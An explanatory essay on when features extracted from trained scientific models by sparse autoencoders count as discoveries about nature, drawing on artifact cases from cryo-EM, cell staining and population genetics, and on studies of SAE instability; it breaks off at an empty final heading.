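# When a feature found inside a trained model counts as a discovery about nature

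## What a feature is and how it becomes a claim about nature

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Most of it concerns language models, but researchers have also used its methods to look for features in models of proteins, genomes, cells, materials and particle collisions. A feature is a direction or unit in a model's internal numbers that responds to a property someone can describe, such as "this part of the protein binds zinc". Because these models learned from data about the natural world, a feature might correspond to something in nature that nobody had noticed, and some groups have claimed this about features they found. Judging such a claim takes some knowledge of what the models do, how researchers extract features, and where the descriptions of those features come from.

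### Two kinds of scientific model

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Biologists write it as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, or residue; the string for insulin begins MALWMRLLPLLA. A protein language model is trained on enormous numbers of these strings. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026) describes how ESM-2, a widely studied model, is trained. Training hides about 15% of the residues at random and adjusts the network until it predicts the hidden letters well from the visible ones. The training data doesn't include the proteins' structures or functions, yet researchers can recover from the model which residues touch when the chain folds.

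Researchers disagree about how much to read into that success. Biohub (2026), a non-profit research organisation, trained a newer model called ESMC on about 2.8 billion sequences. It argues that evolution tends to keep proteins that work, so a model that predicts what evolution keeps will learn the physical rules behind it. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, point to evidence for a more modest reading, that such models mainly store patterns of coevolution, in which residues change together over evolutionary time. Accurate predictions are compatible with either view. A feature in a protein model may therefore reflect the physics of folding, or only a pattern among the sequences that survived and ended up in a database.

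The counterpart in chemistry and materials science is the interatomic potential, which takes the positions and elements of a set of atoms and predicts their energy and the force on each atom. Older potentials used formulas that experts built from physical reasoning. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) explains that machine-learned potentials are instead fitted directly to quantum-mechanical calculations. These calculations commonly use density functional theory (DFT), which works out the energy from the electrons. DFT is slow, and its computing time grows as the cube of the number of atoms. A trained potential's computing time grows only in proportion to that number, and a calculation that takes hours with DFT takes less than a second. In *UMA*, Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025) trained a family of potentials on close to 500 million DFT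 examples. These potentials imitate DFT calculations, which are themselves approximations to nature.

Both kinds of model turn an input into a prediction through a series of layers. An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one input. The small version of ESM-2 that Simon and Zou studied has six layers, and each produces 320 numbers for every residue. An interatomic potential computes a list for every atom.

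The numbers are unlabeled, but a researcher who already has a property in mind can test whether they encode it. *In the age of big data and AI* (2026) reports that a plain linear regression on the activations of *MACE*, another interatomic potential, predicts the electric charge on atoms and the strength of their bonds. Such a test, called a probe, can only detect properties the researcher thought to test for, so finding others takes a different tool.

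### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

The obvious place to start is the single neuron, one entry in the list. Simon and Zou compared ESM-2's neurons with 433 kinds of annotation in Swiss-Prot, a database of curator-reviewed proteins. No layer had more than 46 neurons that clearly matched any of these annotations. Many neurons, in this model and others, respond to several things that seem unrelated.

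Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed and tested an explanation called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A space of 320 dimensions can hold only 320 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If each feature gets one of these nearly perpendicular directions, reading off one feature picks up a little of the others. This interference does little harm as long as most features are absent most of the time. In one of their small artificial networks, five features shared two neurons. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

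*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller case that can be worked out by hand. Two independent features are each present (value 1) with probability p and otherwise absent (value 0). A single neuron stores their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. A reader that takes positive values of h as the first feature and negative values as the second is wrong only when both are present, which happens with probability p². It recovers 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% when p is 0.01. A linear reader recovers at most 50%, however rare the features are. So one neuron can carry two features, provided that they are rare and the reader is nonlinear.

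*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that superposition is still a hypothesis in large trained models. Neurons can respond to several things for other reasons. For example, two features might be at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons. Each neuron would then respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the tool that the hypothesis inspired. It is a second, small network that researchers train on the activations of the first, and it rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions out of many. Two equations define it:

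z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here x is the activation, a list of 320 numbers for the small ESM-2. The encoder E is a table of learned weights that turns x into a much longer list, with 10,240 numbers in Simon and Zou's SAEs. The list b holds a learned offset for each entry, and ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. Each entry of the resulting list z is the value of one latent, and a latent "fires" when its value is above zero. The decoder D has one column per latent, and each column is a direction in the original 320-dimensional space. The SAE multiplies each column by the value of its latent, then adds up the results and a final offset c to get x̂, its reconstruction of the activation. The columns together form the dictionary.

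Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over a large collection of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its reconstruction. The term ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' values, and it penalizes having many of them active. The researcher sets λ, which determines how much accuracy to trade for sparsity. Counting the active latents would be a more direct penalty, but a count changes in jumps, so it can't guide training that works by small adjustments. An SAE could reduce the ‖z‖₁ penalty without using fewer latents by shrinking all their values and lengthening the columns of D to compensate, so researchers usually hold the columns at length one. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents. The one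 that Biohub has studied most on ESMC turns 2,560 numbers into 16,384 latents and keeps 64 of them for each residue, according to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026).

Training rewards short and accurate rewriting of the model's activations. No part of the loss refers to proteins, or to what the model does with those activations afterwards. Researchers hope that the latents also line up with biology, but they have to check whether they do.

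In ESM-2, Simon and Zou found up to 2,548 latents in a layer that matched a Swiss-Prot annotation, covering as many as 143 different annotations, while the neurons covered 15. They take this as strong evidence of superposition. It is good evidence that neurons are the wrong unit, but weaker evidence of superposition, because 143 properties would fit into 320 dimensions without overlap. The case for superposition depends on whether the 2,548 latents represent that many finer properties or repeat the same few.

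It is safer to treat a latent as a candidate feature, though many papers call every latent an "SAE feature" as soon as training ends. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reserves "feature" for a structure that both predicts a concept and causally affects the model's behavior. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties humans understand, but saw that this could exclude an important chemical structure found by AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, because people might well not understand it at first. A definition that allows for discoveries has to include such structures.

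### How a latent gets its label

In an invented example, a researcher studies latent 4,117 of an SAE trained on ESM-2. She runs 50,000 proteins through the model and the SAE and records the latent's value at every residue. In each of the forty proteins where the latent fires most strongly, it peaks on a single histidine (an amino acid) within a similar sequence.

Next the researcher compares the latent's firings with the database. The latent fires on 50 residues in a test set. Of these, 45 lie in sites that Swiss-Prot marks as zinc-binding, each in a different site, and the test set has 60 such sites. Precision, the share of firings that hit a marked site, is 45/50 = 0.90. Recall, the share of marked sites that the latent hits, is 45/60 = 0.75. F1, their harmonic mean, is 2 × 0.90 × 0.75 / (0.90 + 0.75), or about 0.82. Simon and Zou count anything above 0.5 as a match, so this latent counts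 as one. The researcher, or more likely a language model, then examines the top proteins and writes the description "histidine in a zinc-binding site".

The score depends heavily on whether recall is counted by residue or by region. One latent in Simon and Zou's study fires only at two positions in a family of enzymes called tyrosine recombinases. Its recall is 0.011 when counted by residue, because the annotated region is hundreds of residues long, and 1.0 when counted by region, the method used in the zinc example. Counting by region is reasonable because a latent may pick out one part of a larger whole, but the resulting label names the whole region even though the latent responds to only two residues in it.

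Swiss-Prot supplies labels for fewer than 20% of the latents. For the others, Simon and Zou had a language model write descriptions from example proteins, then use each description to predict how strongly the latent would activate on held-out proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72 across 1,200 latents. Biohub has since had AI agents describe all of the roughly 16,000 latents in its main SAE. Biohub says its pipeline maps them onto known biology from protein databases.

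A latent can also fit several labels at once. Setlur and colleagues tested the latents of the small ESM-2 against the local shape of the protein's backbone, short sequence patterns, and position in the chain. In the last layer, 94% were significantly associated with shape and 77% with a sequence pattern, and nearly all of the latents associated with a sequence pattern were also associated with shape. Significance here means only that the match was stronger than under a random shuffle, and some of the matches were weak. Still, "fires on this shape" and "fires on this sequence pattern" would often both be true of the same latent, and whoever writes the description chooses between them.

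### Four questions between a latent and a discovery

"Latent 4,117 fires on zinc-binding sites" is a statement about an SAE, a model and a database, whereas a discovery would be a statement about proteins. Researchers do move from one to the other, sometimes openly. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams and colleagues (2025) found latents that helped to predict properties of proteins but had no known function, and hypothesized that these latents play a role in unknown mechanisms. That is reasonable as a hypothesis, but turning it into a finding means answering four questions.

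A feature may come from the SAE rather than the model, because the SAE is also a trained network and its makers' choices shape what it finds. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* notes that a small dictionary may have one latent for all metal-binding sites, where a large one has separate latents for zinc fingers, iron–sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raise a deeper doubt in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They found that SAEs whose directions stay close to their random starting values score nearly as well as ordinary ones on standard tests. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from weakest to strongest: the activations carry some information about the feature; a decoder can read it accurately; the method has recovered its actual direction; the reconstruction can replace the activation without changing what the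 model does; changing the feature changes the output by the expected route; and the whole account predicts cases that nobody used in building it. All six levels concern the model, so a feature could reach the top level and still be a copy of a mistake in the training data.

We therefore have to ask whether the feature tracks nature or the way the data were made. Suppose most of the zinc-binding proteins in the database came from one group of bacteria. Latent 4,117 might then respond to some quirk of that group's sequences and score just as well. The problem is easy to see in interatomic potentials. Wood and colleagues trained their models on datasets made with different DFT software and different approximations, so each input includes a code specifying which dataset's settings to reproduce. By design, these models partly represent how the calculations were run. Most models get no such code,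 so whatever they learn about how their data were made is not labeled.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are at their best in discovering unknown concepts. They call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have named it in advance, even if it is familiar once found. Being new to science is a much stricter standard. Descriptions drawn from databases favour what is already known, but a missing database entry is weak evidence that a pattern is new, because specialists may have known the pattern for years. Experimental work on motifs, the short sequence patterns that go with a function, is so slow that the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database held only about 350 of them in 2025, according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*.

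The last question is whether it is a pattern or a mechanism. A mechanism consists of parts and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon. If a histidine keeps turning up in a certain stretch of letters, that is a pattern. The mechanism would be how the histidine and its neighbours hold the zinc ion, and what the protein does with it. The word can be confusing here because "mechanistic interpretability" is the usual name for the study of how a model computes its output. A complete account of how ESM-2 predicts a hidden histidine would explain ESM-2, but it would not add to what we know about the chemistry of zinc.

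Two kinds of evidence help answer these questions. The first is agreement, when a second SAE, a different model or an older technique such as sequence alignment gives the same result. The second is intervention, when a researcher changes something and observes the effect. A researcher can test a claim about the model by setting latent 4,117 to zero and checking ESM-2's predictions. To test a claim about the protein, they can replace the histidine in a real protein and measure whether it still binds zinc.

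Companies already use scientific results to market this kind of work. Goodfire, which interprets other organisations' models, found a possible blood biomarker for Alzheimer's disease in a model of DNA fragments, and promotes it as the "first major finding in the natural sciences obtained from reverse-engineering a foundation model". On the same web page, it offers customers a way to confirm whether their models' predictions rest on real biological structure or on artifacts of the dataset. However, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* states in its limitations section that interpretability can show which features drive a model's predictions, but not whether those features reflect the biology of the disease or artifacts of data collection.

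## What makes an observation an artifact

Goodfire's caveat depends on the word "artifact", which scientists apply to almost anything that goes wrong with data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the word to the Latin for something made by art, and notes that experimental scientists sometimes use it for results that aren't manifestations of natural phenomena. Noise and programming mistakes also fit that description, so we need a narrower definition to judge a feature.

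### A real cause and a wrong attribution

While doing fieldwork in a Princeton laboratory, the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen watched two biologists spend months trying to convince reviewers that their main finding was a result and not an artifact. According to *One researcher's artifact is another's result*, an article from her university, WashU, Dan-Cohen looked for a standard definition in the philosophy of science, found none, and wrote one with the philosopher Carl Craver. The causal part of their definition describes a chain of causes that runs from the thing under study, through the instrument, to the data. An artifact occurs when some other process interferes with that chain. The pragmatic part is that the right chain depends on what the researcher wants to know. Kidney stones, for example, produce sparkles on a sonogram. An anatomist should treat the sparkles as artifacts because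 the kidney itself contains nothing like them, but for a doctor looking for stones, they are the result.

Feest (2022), in *Data quality, experimental artifacts, and the reactivity of the psychological subject matter*, reaches a similar view by looking at how experimenters reason. In her main example, from 1988, volunteers rated cartoons while holding a pen either in their teeth, which works the muscles used in smiling, or in their lips. The teeth group found the cartoons slightly funnier. The psychologists concluded that the muscles affect emotion directly, without the person noticing the smile. Their inference also assumes that the pen worked the right muscles, that the ratings measured emotion, and that nothing else, such as a wish to please the experimenter, made the difference. If any of these assumptions is false, the inference is unsound, and Feest calls its conclusion an artifact.

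On both accounts, the data have a real cause, and the mistake is in how someone interprets them. So we can define an artifact as a result that comes from the instrument, the preparation or the analysis, but that someone wrongly attributes to the thing studied. We can check for one by asking whether the same result would have appeared if the thing studied had lacked the supposed property.

This definition is narrower than Feest's, which also covers results that confounders produce. The invented zinc-binding latent from earlier, latent 4,117, shows why the distinction is worth keeping. Its precision of 0.90 came from 50 firings, so another 50 might easily give 0.86 or 0.94. This variation is noise, and it shrinks as the researcher tests more proteins. If her script counted residues from zero while the database counted from one, every comparison would be off by one residue. She could remove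 that error by correcting the script.

An artifact can arise even when every step goes as intended. Suppose she chose latent 4,117 because it had the best zinc score of all 10,240 latents. The highest of that many scores is partly due to luck, even if no latent has anything to do with zinc, so choosing it builds that luck into her result. Scoring the latent again on fresh proteins would expose the problem. But that might not help if the latent was responding to a quirk of one group of bacteria, as imagined earlier. The quirk would be real, and a different instrument would find it too, but it wouldn't be zinc binding. The remedy for a confounded effect like this is different data, whereas the remedy for an artifact is usually a different method.

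Repeating an experiment doesn't reliably separate genuine effects from artifacts. Seventeen laboratories repeated the pen study and found no effect. Unlike the original team, they had told their volunteers that a camera was filming them. In 2018 another group ran the study both ways and found the effect only when nobody mentioned a camera. Feest concludes that a real effect can be fragile, and that a repeatable effect may still not support the claim researchers base on it, since an artifact with a stable cause will turn up every time.

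### The Golgi apparatus

In 1898 the Italian physician Camillo Golgi treated nerve cells from a barn owl with potassium dichromate and silver nitrate, and saw a black network inside them. Biologists argued for more than fifty years about whether living cells contain it. The stain worked on some cells and failed on their neighbours, the shape of the network changed with the staining recipe, and nobody could see it reliably in living, unstained cells. The network could also have been metal from the stains that had settled on fatty material rearranged by the chemicals. In 1949 George Palade and Albert Claude argued for a version of this explanation. They concluded that the network was only myelin figures, the layered threads that fatty droplets can form when they swell during common laboratory treatments of the cell.

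Electron microscopes ended most of the doubt in the 1950s. In thin slices of many kinds of cell, they showed stacks of flattened sacs where the stains had shown a network. Microscopists had prepared those slices with osmium, one of the suspect chemicals, so a sceptic could still blame the preparation. That became much harder in the 1960s, when Palade's own laboratory gave pancreas cells a brief dose of radioactive amino acids and followed the newly made protein. It appeared first where the cell assembles proteins, some minutes later in the Golgi region, and later still in granules ready for release. Every sample went through the same chemicals, so they couldn't explain why the protein was in the Golgi region at one time and not at another.

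The black network on Golgi's slides was a deposit of silver salt that no living cell contains, so in one sense the preparation made it. But the deposit formed where an organelle was, and would not have formed there without it. Golgi was right to attribute the network to an organelle, so it was not an artifact. Feest points out that experimenters manufacture all their data, and that this does no harm as long as the causes behind the data fit the claim. The mesosome, a supposed organelle of bacteria, raised the same suspicion and was an artifact, because the preparation had created the structure itself.

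### Einstein from noise

An analysis can create a structure without any chemistry, and the best-known case comes from cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), which images frozen molecules with a beam of electrons. The beam damages the molecules, so microscopists keep it weak, and each picture is mostly noise. To recover the molecule, they line up many thousands of pictures against a reference, which is often a guess at what the molecule looks like, and average them.

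The danger is that the reference can end up in the result. *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM* reprints a demonstration that Maxim Shatsky and colleagues published in 2009: they took 1,000 images of pure noise, used a photograph of Einstein as the reference, and got a picture of Einstein. Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024), in *Einstein from Noise*, worked out why. Call the photograph x and the noise images n₁ to n_M. The computer slides the photograph over each noise image and, at every position, multiplies the overlapping pixels and adds up the products. This sum, the cross-correlation, is large where bright happens to fall on bright and dark on dark. The computer keeps the best position, shifts the noise image back by that amount, and averages all the shifted images:

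sᵢ = the shift s that makes ⟨nᵢ, Tₛx⟩ largest

x̂ = (1/M) · (the sum over i of nᵢ shifted back by sᵢ)

Here Tₛx is the photograph moved by s pixels, and the brackets stand for the multiplying and adding.

The effect appears even with a two-pixel reference, bright on the left and dark on the right. Each noise image is a pair of random numbers from a standard bell curve, which has an average of zero. The only possible shifts are to leave the pair alone or swap it. The best match puts the larger number on the left, so the computer swaps the pair whenever the right-hand number is larger. The larger number averages 0.56 and the smaller −0.56, so the average image is bright on the left and dark on the right. If the computer had shifted the images at random, both pixels would have averaged zero.

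A real photograph has thousands of possible shifts instead of two, so the best accidental match is closer. Balanov and colleagues prove that, for large images that don't closely resemble shifted copies of themselves, the average approaches the photograph multiplied by σ√(2 ln d), where σ is the noise level and d is the number of possible shifts. With 10,000 shifts, the factor is about 4.3σ. For smaller images, the copy is less exact. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position, and in general only the positions converge to those in the photograph. The positions determine where edges and contours fall, so the face is recognisable even if its contrasts are wrong.

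The average squared error in the positions shrinks in proportion to 1/M, where M is the number of noise images, so adding more of them makes the image of Einstein clearer. Ordinary noise, by contrast, fades as images are added. A scientist who trusted a result because it sharpened with more data would be misled here.

In 2013, after a group published a three-dimensional structure of an HIV protein, Richard Henderson, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on cryo-EM, argued that the images behind it might contain no protein. *Validation of 3D EM Reconstructions* tested the images once they became available and reports that, with more than about a hundred images, computer-generated noise aligned to the published structure as well as the real images did, and that the noise alone was enough to give the claimed resolution of about 6 ångströms. In *Quantitative analysis of 3D alignment quality*,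 most of the 124,478 disputed images failed to align reliably with the structure, while most of the 88,125 images behind another group's HIV structure succeeded. The charge of artifact applies only to one map and the evidence offered for it, since the protein exists and cryo-EM can image it.

The effect can also occur without shifting. In cryo-electron tomography, a related technique that works on three-dimensional images, a program usually has to find the molecules first by searching for anything that resembles a template. *Structure from Noise* (2025) describes such a search through pure noise, using 50 rotated views of the enzyme beta-galactosidase as the template. The program picked out 20,000 fragments, and the structure built from them had a correlation of 0.9 with the template.

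Chen, McMullan and colleagues (2013) describe a good control for this kind of problem in *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution*. They replaced the fine detail in their images with noise and repeated the whole analysis, so any fine detail in the new map had to come from the processing. They also say that researchers in the field are reluctant to use the main safeguards against overfitting because these give lower resolution estimates.

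### Waves on the genetic map of Europe

Einstein gets into the average because someone supplied a photograph. The next example had no photograph or other template, only a mathematical requirement.

From the late 1970s, Luca Cavalli-Sforza and his colleagues summarised the genetics of Europe with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the combination of gene frequencies that varies most between populations, called the first component, and gives each population a score on it. It then does the same for the combination that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Plotted on a map, the scores formed smooth gradients and waves. The gradient for the first component ran from the Near East towards the northwest, and Cavalli-Sforza's group interpreted it as the result of early farmers spreading into Europe. They linked other components to other migrations.

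John Novembre and Matthew Stephens tested that reading in 2008. They simulated a grid of populations that exchanged migrants only with their neighbours and at a constant rate, with no expansions. PCA of the simulated genes gave the same sorts of gradients, saddles and mounds as the published maps.

Three villages in a row show why. Suppose that the gene frequencies of neighbouring villages have a correlation of 0.8, and those of the two end villages 0.64, because people marry nearby. After PCA subtracts the average, the first component scores the villages 1, 0 and −1 and accounts for 71% of the variation. The second must be uncorrelated with the first, so its scores can only be 1, −2 and 1. Marriage between nearby villages produced both patterns, but a historian might mistake the first for a migration along the row and the second for an expansion out of the middle village. With evenly spaced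 villages, the two patterns come out in this order whenever neighbours resemble each other more than the ends do. With more villages, each further component has to change sign more often to stay uncorrelated with the earlier ones, which makes it look like a wave.

The waves do have a real cause, which is that nearby populations tend to be alike. The mistake was to attribute their shapes to particular migrations. Yet ancient DNA has since shown that people from Anatolia did bring farming to much of Europe. Feest's definition fits this case badly because it calls the conclusion itself the artifact, and this conclusion was true. It is better to call the gradient an artifact when researchers offered it as evidence of a migration. Similarly, finding that a feature is an artifact removes a reason to believe in the phenomenon but doesn't show that the phenomenon is absent.

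A sparse autoencoder (SAE) resembles both of these analyses. For each activation, it selects the few directions that fit best, and training adjusts those directions to fit better still. It also requires most latents to be inactive, much as PCA requires components to be uncorrelated. The Biohub SAE that keeps 64 of its 16,384 latents would keep 64 for any residue, and even for random numbers. So the fact that a latent rarely fires is no evidence that the protein model stores rare, separate features, because the SAE would produce that rarity either way. A match between a latent and zinc-binding sites on new proteins is better evidence, because nothing in the SAE's training refers to zinc.

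### Features that predict well and mean nothing to people

The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks deep learning needs its own theory of artifacts. His paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) starts from images altered to fool a neural network. In the standard example, a change too small for people to notice makes a network label a picture of a panda a "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Alterations that fooled one network often fooled others too, and often produced the same wrong label. This counted against researchers' first assumption, that such networks had memorised noise peculiar to their training images, because an alteration that exploited such noise should not have worked on other networks.

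In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made invisible changes to pictures so that a trained network would misclassify them, then used its mistakes as the labels. A picture of a dog might carry the label "cat", although any person would see a dog. They trained a second network only on these pictures, and it did well at recognising real cats in ordinary photographs. It could only have learned this from the invisible changes, so the changes must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of cats. In another experiment, networks trained on images with such patterns removed were harder to fool but less accurate. Eric Wallace objected that the wrong labels came from a trained network and might have passed on what that network had learned. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, but replied that the first network could have passed on only the invisible patterns.

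Buckner starts from the result that some features people can't recognise help networks to classify new data, so they can't be noise. He argues that this doesn't show they are real properties of the world that we are too limited to see, because artifacts can predict things too. A lens flare in a photograph carries information about where the light was and how strong it was, even though the flare was not in the scene. When Buckner lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest on his cycling route would set off a visual migraine. He had them nowhere else in the country, so the jagged pattern in his vision was a perfect sign that he was riding through that forest, even though the pattern was not part of the forest.

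He also argues that being unintelligible doesn't make a feature an artifact. Many birds have an extra type of colour-detecting cell and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us, and those contrasts may explain a mating display. If neither predictive success nor human understanding is enough to determine whether a feature is an artifact, we have to find out how it arises. Nobody has a systematic account of how features arise in neural networks.

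Under the definition given above, the features that Ilyas and colleagues found are not artifacts if the claim is only that photographs of cats tend to contain them. The second network's success on ordinary photographs is good evidence for that claim. If the claim is about cats themselves, a pattern that came from the way cameras process fine fur would be an artifact of the instrument, and a pattern that came from the sofas on which people photograph their cats would be a confounder. Either pattern would still predict cats in new photographs taken with the same kinds of camera in the same living rooms, just as a lens flare predicts the sun's position in every new picture taken with the same lens. Testing on such photographs therefore can't tell these possibilities apart.

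Whether a feature is an artifact therefore depends on the claim it is used to support, so "artifact" is not a kind of feature in the way that "edge detector" might be. The flare is good evidence of where the sun was, and is an artifact only for someone who takes it for an object in the scene. Buckner recognises that the label depends on the viewer's purpose, and gives the example of a *Star Trek* viewer who mistakes a flare for a phaser beam. This complicates his hope of sorting features into artifacts and real ones, since the same feature can be either.

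Buckner argues convincingly that we need to trace where features come from, but less convincingly that deep learning needs its own theory. The Einstein image came from picking the best match and the genetic waves from imposing a mathematical form, and statisticians understood both effects without reference to neural networks. Other artifacts are specific to particular network designs. Early image-generating networks covered their pictures with faint checkerboards, which engineers traced to the step size of one operation and reduced by replacing that operation. For features with no known origin, Buckner suggests running many methods with different settings on the same data and seeing which features persist. But he acknowledges that until we know which settings produce which features, we don't know which settings to vary.

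## Whether the feature belongs to the model or to the method that found it

Buckner's suggestion to run many methods and keep whatever persists works best if the data support only one answer. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the available observations are enough, in principle, to determine it uniquely. A model's features often aren't identifiable, because two quite different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well. Which dictionary a method finds then depends on something other than the activations, such as the sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

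### Two dictionaries for the same activations

Suppose a protein model receives only two kinds of residue, equally often. One kind binds a metal (property A). The other binds a metal and belongs to a zinc finger (property B), a small fold that a zinc ion holds together. The model represents A and B with perpendicular unit vectors a and b. Its activation is therefore a for a residue that only binds a metal, and a + b for a zinc-finger residue.

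With the dictionary {a, b}, the SAE needs one latent for the metal-only residues and two for the zinc fingers, or 1.5 on average. With {a, a + b}, it needs one latent for each. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the SAE's loss is lower for the sparser one, {a, a + b}. This is also true with the ‖z‖₁ penalty, which adds up the latents' values instead of counting the active latents. If all columns have length one, the column for a + b is (a + b)/√2 and its latent takes the value √2, so the average penalty is (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.21, against 1.5 for {a, b}.

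An ordinary encoder can produce these latents. If the encoder weights of the first latent are a − b, its value is 1 for the activation a and 0 for a + b. The latent therefore fires on every metal-binding residue except those in zinc fingers. A researcher would find metal-binding sites in all of its top examples and label it "metal-binding". The latent's precision would be 1.0 and its recall 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67, well above Simon and Zou's threshold. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat zinc fingers as metal-binding.

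Researchers call this absorption, because a specific latent has absorbed some of the cases that belong to a general one. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) mentions an example from language models, where a latent for words starting with L may fail to fire on "lion" because "lion" has its own latent. In a related effect called splitting, a larger SAE has several narrower latents in place of one latent in a small SAE, as with Biohub's metal-binding sites.

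Optimizing for sparsity can also produce a latent for a mere combination of properties. Suppose that A alone, B alone and both together are equally common, and the SAE has room for a third column. The dictionary {a, b} uses 1.33 active latents on average, and adding the column a + b reduces this to 1. The new latent fires only when both properties are present, and a researcher could mistake it for a single new property that the model had learned.

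Calling {a, b} the true dictionary makes a claim about the rest of the model, for example that later layers use a and b separately. The activations at one layer can't settle that. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates the problem with a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units, P and Q, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Someone who only checks which units are enough to reproduce the output will find that P alone, Q alone, and both together all work. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't decide between P and Q, because they are interchangeable. But forcing P to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out the explanation that only Q matters. Forcing Q to 1 in the same way rules out the explanation that only P matters.

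### What changes with the random seed

If the activations don't determine the dictionary, training the SAE again may produce a different one. An SAE's weights start as random numbers set by a seed. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds and paired latents across them to maximize total similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder column each had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its partner's.

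By this measure, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the others. The overlap shrank as the SAEs grew. It was higher for SAEs with the ‖z‖₁ penalty than for those that keep the k largest latents. Earlier studies of small SAEs with that penalty had reported more than 90% overlap.

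Latents with good descriptions did not always recur. One latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it fired. Its partner in the second SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and fired on fragments of longer words. Someone who trained a single SAE could report the first latent in good faith, but a colleague who used another seed would not find it.

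*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) gives a more encouraging picture of what the seed affects. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted, for each latent in one SAE, how many of the others contained a close match. On average about 75% did, but few latents were near that average. Most recurred in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group in almost none.

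Removing a set of stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues chose that ratio because unstable latents fire less often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, so the unstable latents tended to respond to spelling and the stable ones to phrases and meanings.

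The unstable latents changed direction from seed to seed, but together they occupied much the same region of the activation space each time, so they weren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data, where SAEs recovered the region that contained certain features but not the individual features. Similarly, two surveyors can draw accurate maps of the same field with their axes at different angles. An unstable latent may therefore reflect something in the model, even though its exact direction depends on the seed.

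Stability across seeds is useful but doesn't show that a latent is the right unit. In the metal-binding example, the penalty favours {a, a + b} whatever the seed, so SAEs trained from different seeds could all learn the same wrong dictionary. Paulo and Belrose's rule wouldn't distinguish the two dictionaries. The columns b and a + b are 45 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.71, and so are the encoder weights a and a − b. The rule would therefore count every latent as shared, although one "metal-binding" latent fires on twice as many residues as the other.

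### Testing SAEs on features that someone planted

Nobody has a list of the true features in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. Then they trained four types of SAE, giving each one 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time to match the data.

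In the more realistic version of the test, some features appeared in about 6% of the activations and others in only a few per million. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, which would normally be considered a respectable reconstruction. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The features they recovered were almost all among the most common.

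Recovery also depended on the type of SAE. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but its variant BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200. TopK keeps the same number of latents for every input, while BatchTopK lets the number vary and fixes only the average. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the stricter rule allows fewer alternative solutions. But TopK showed no such advantage in their tests on a real model, so Biohub's main SAE may not benefit from also keeping a fixed number of latents per residue.

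These features were independent of one another, whereas real ones overlap, as metal binding and zinc fingers do. The three weaker types also did worse than TopK on another artificial benchmark, in which features are correlated. The loss of rare features is the most worrying result for discovery, because a pattern that biologists have overlooked is more likely to be rare than common.

### SAEs with random parts

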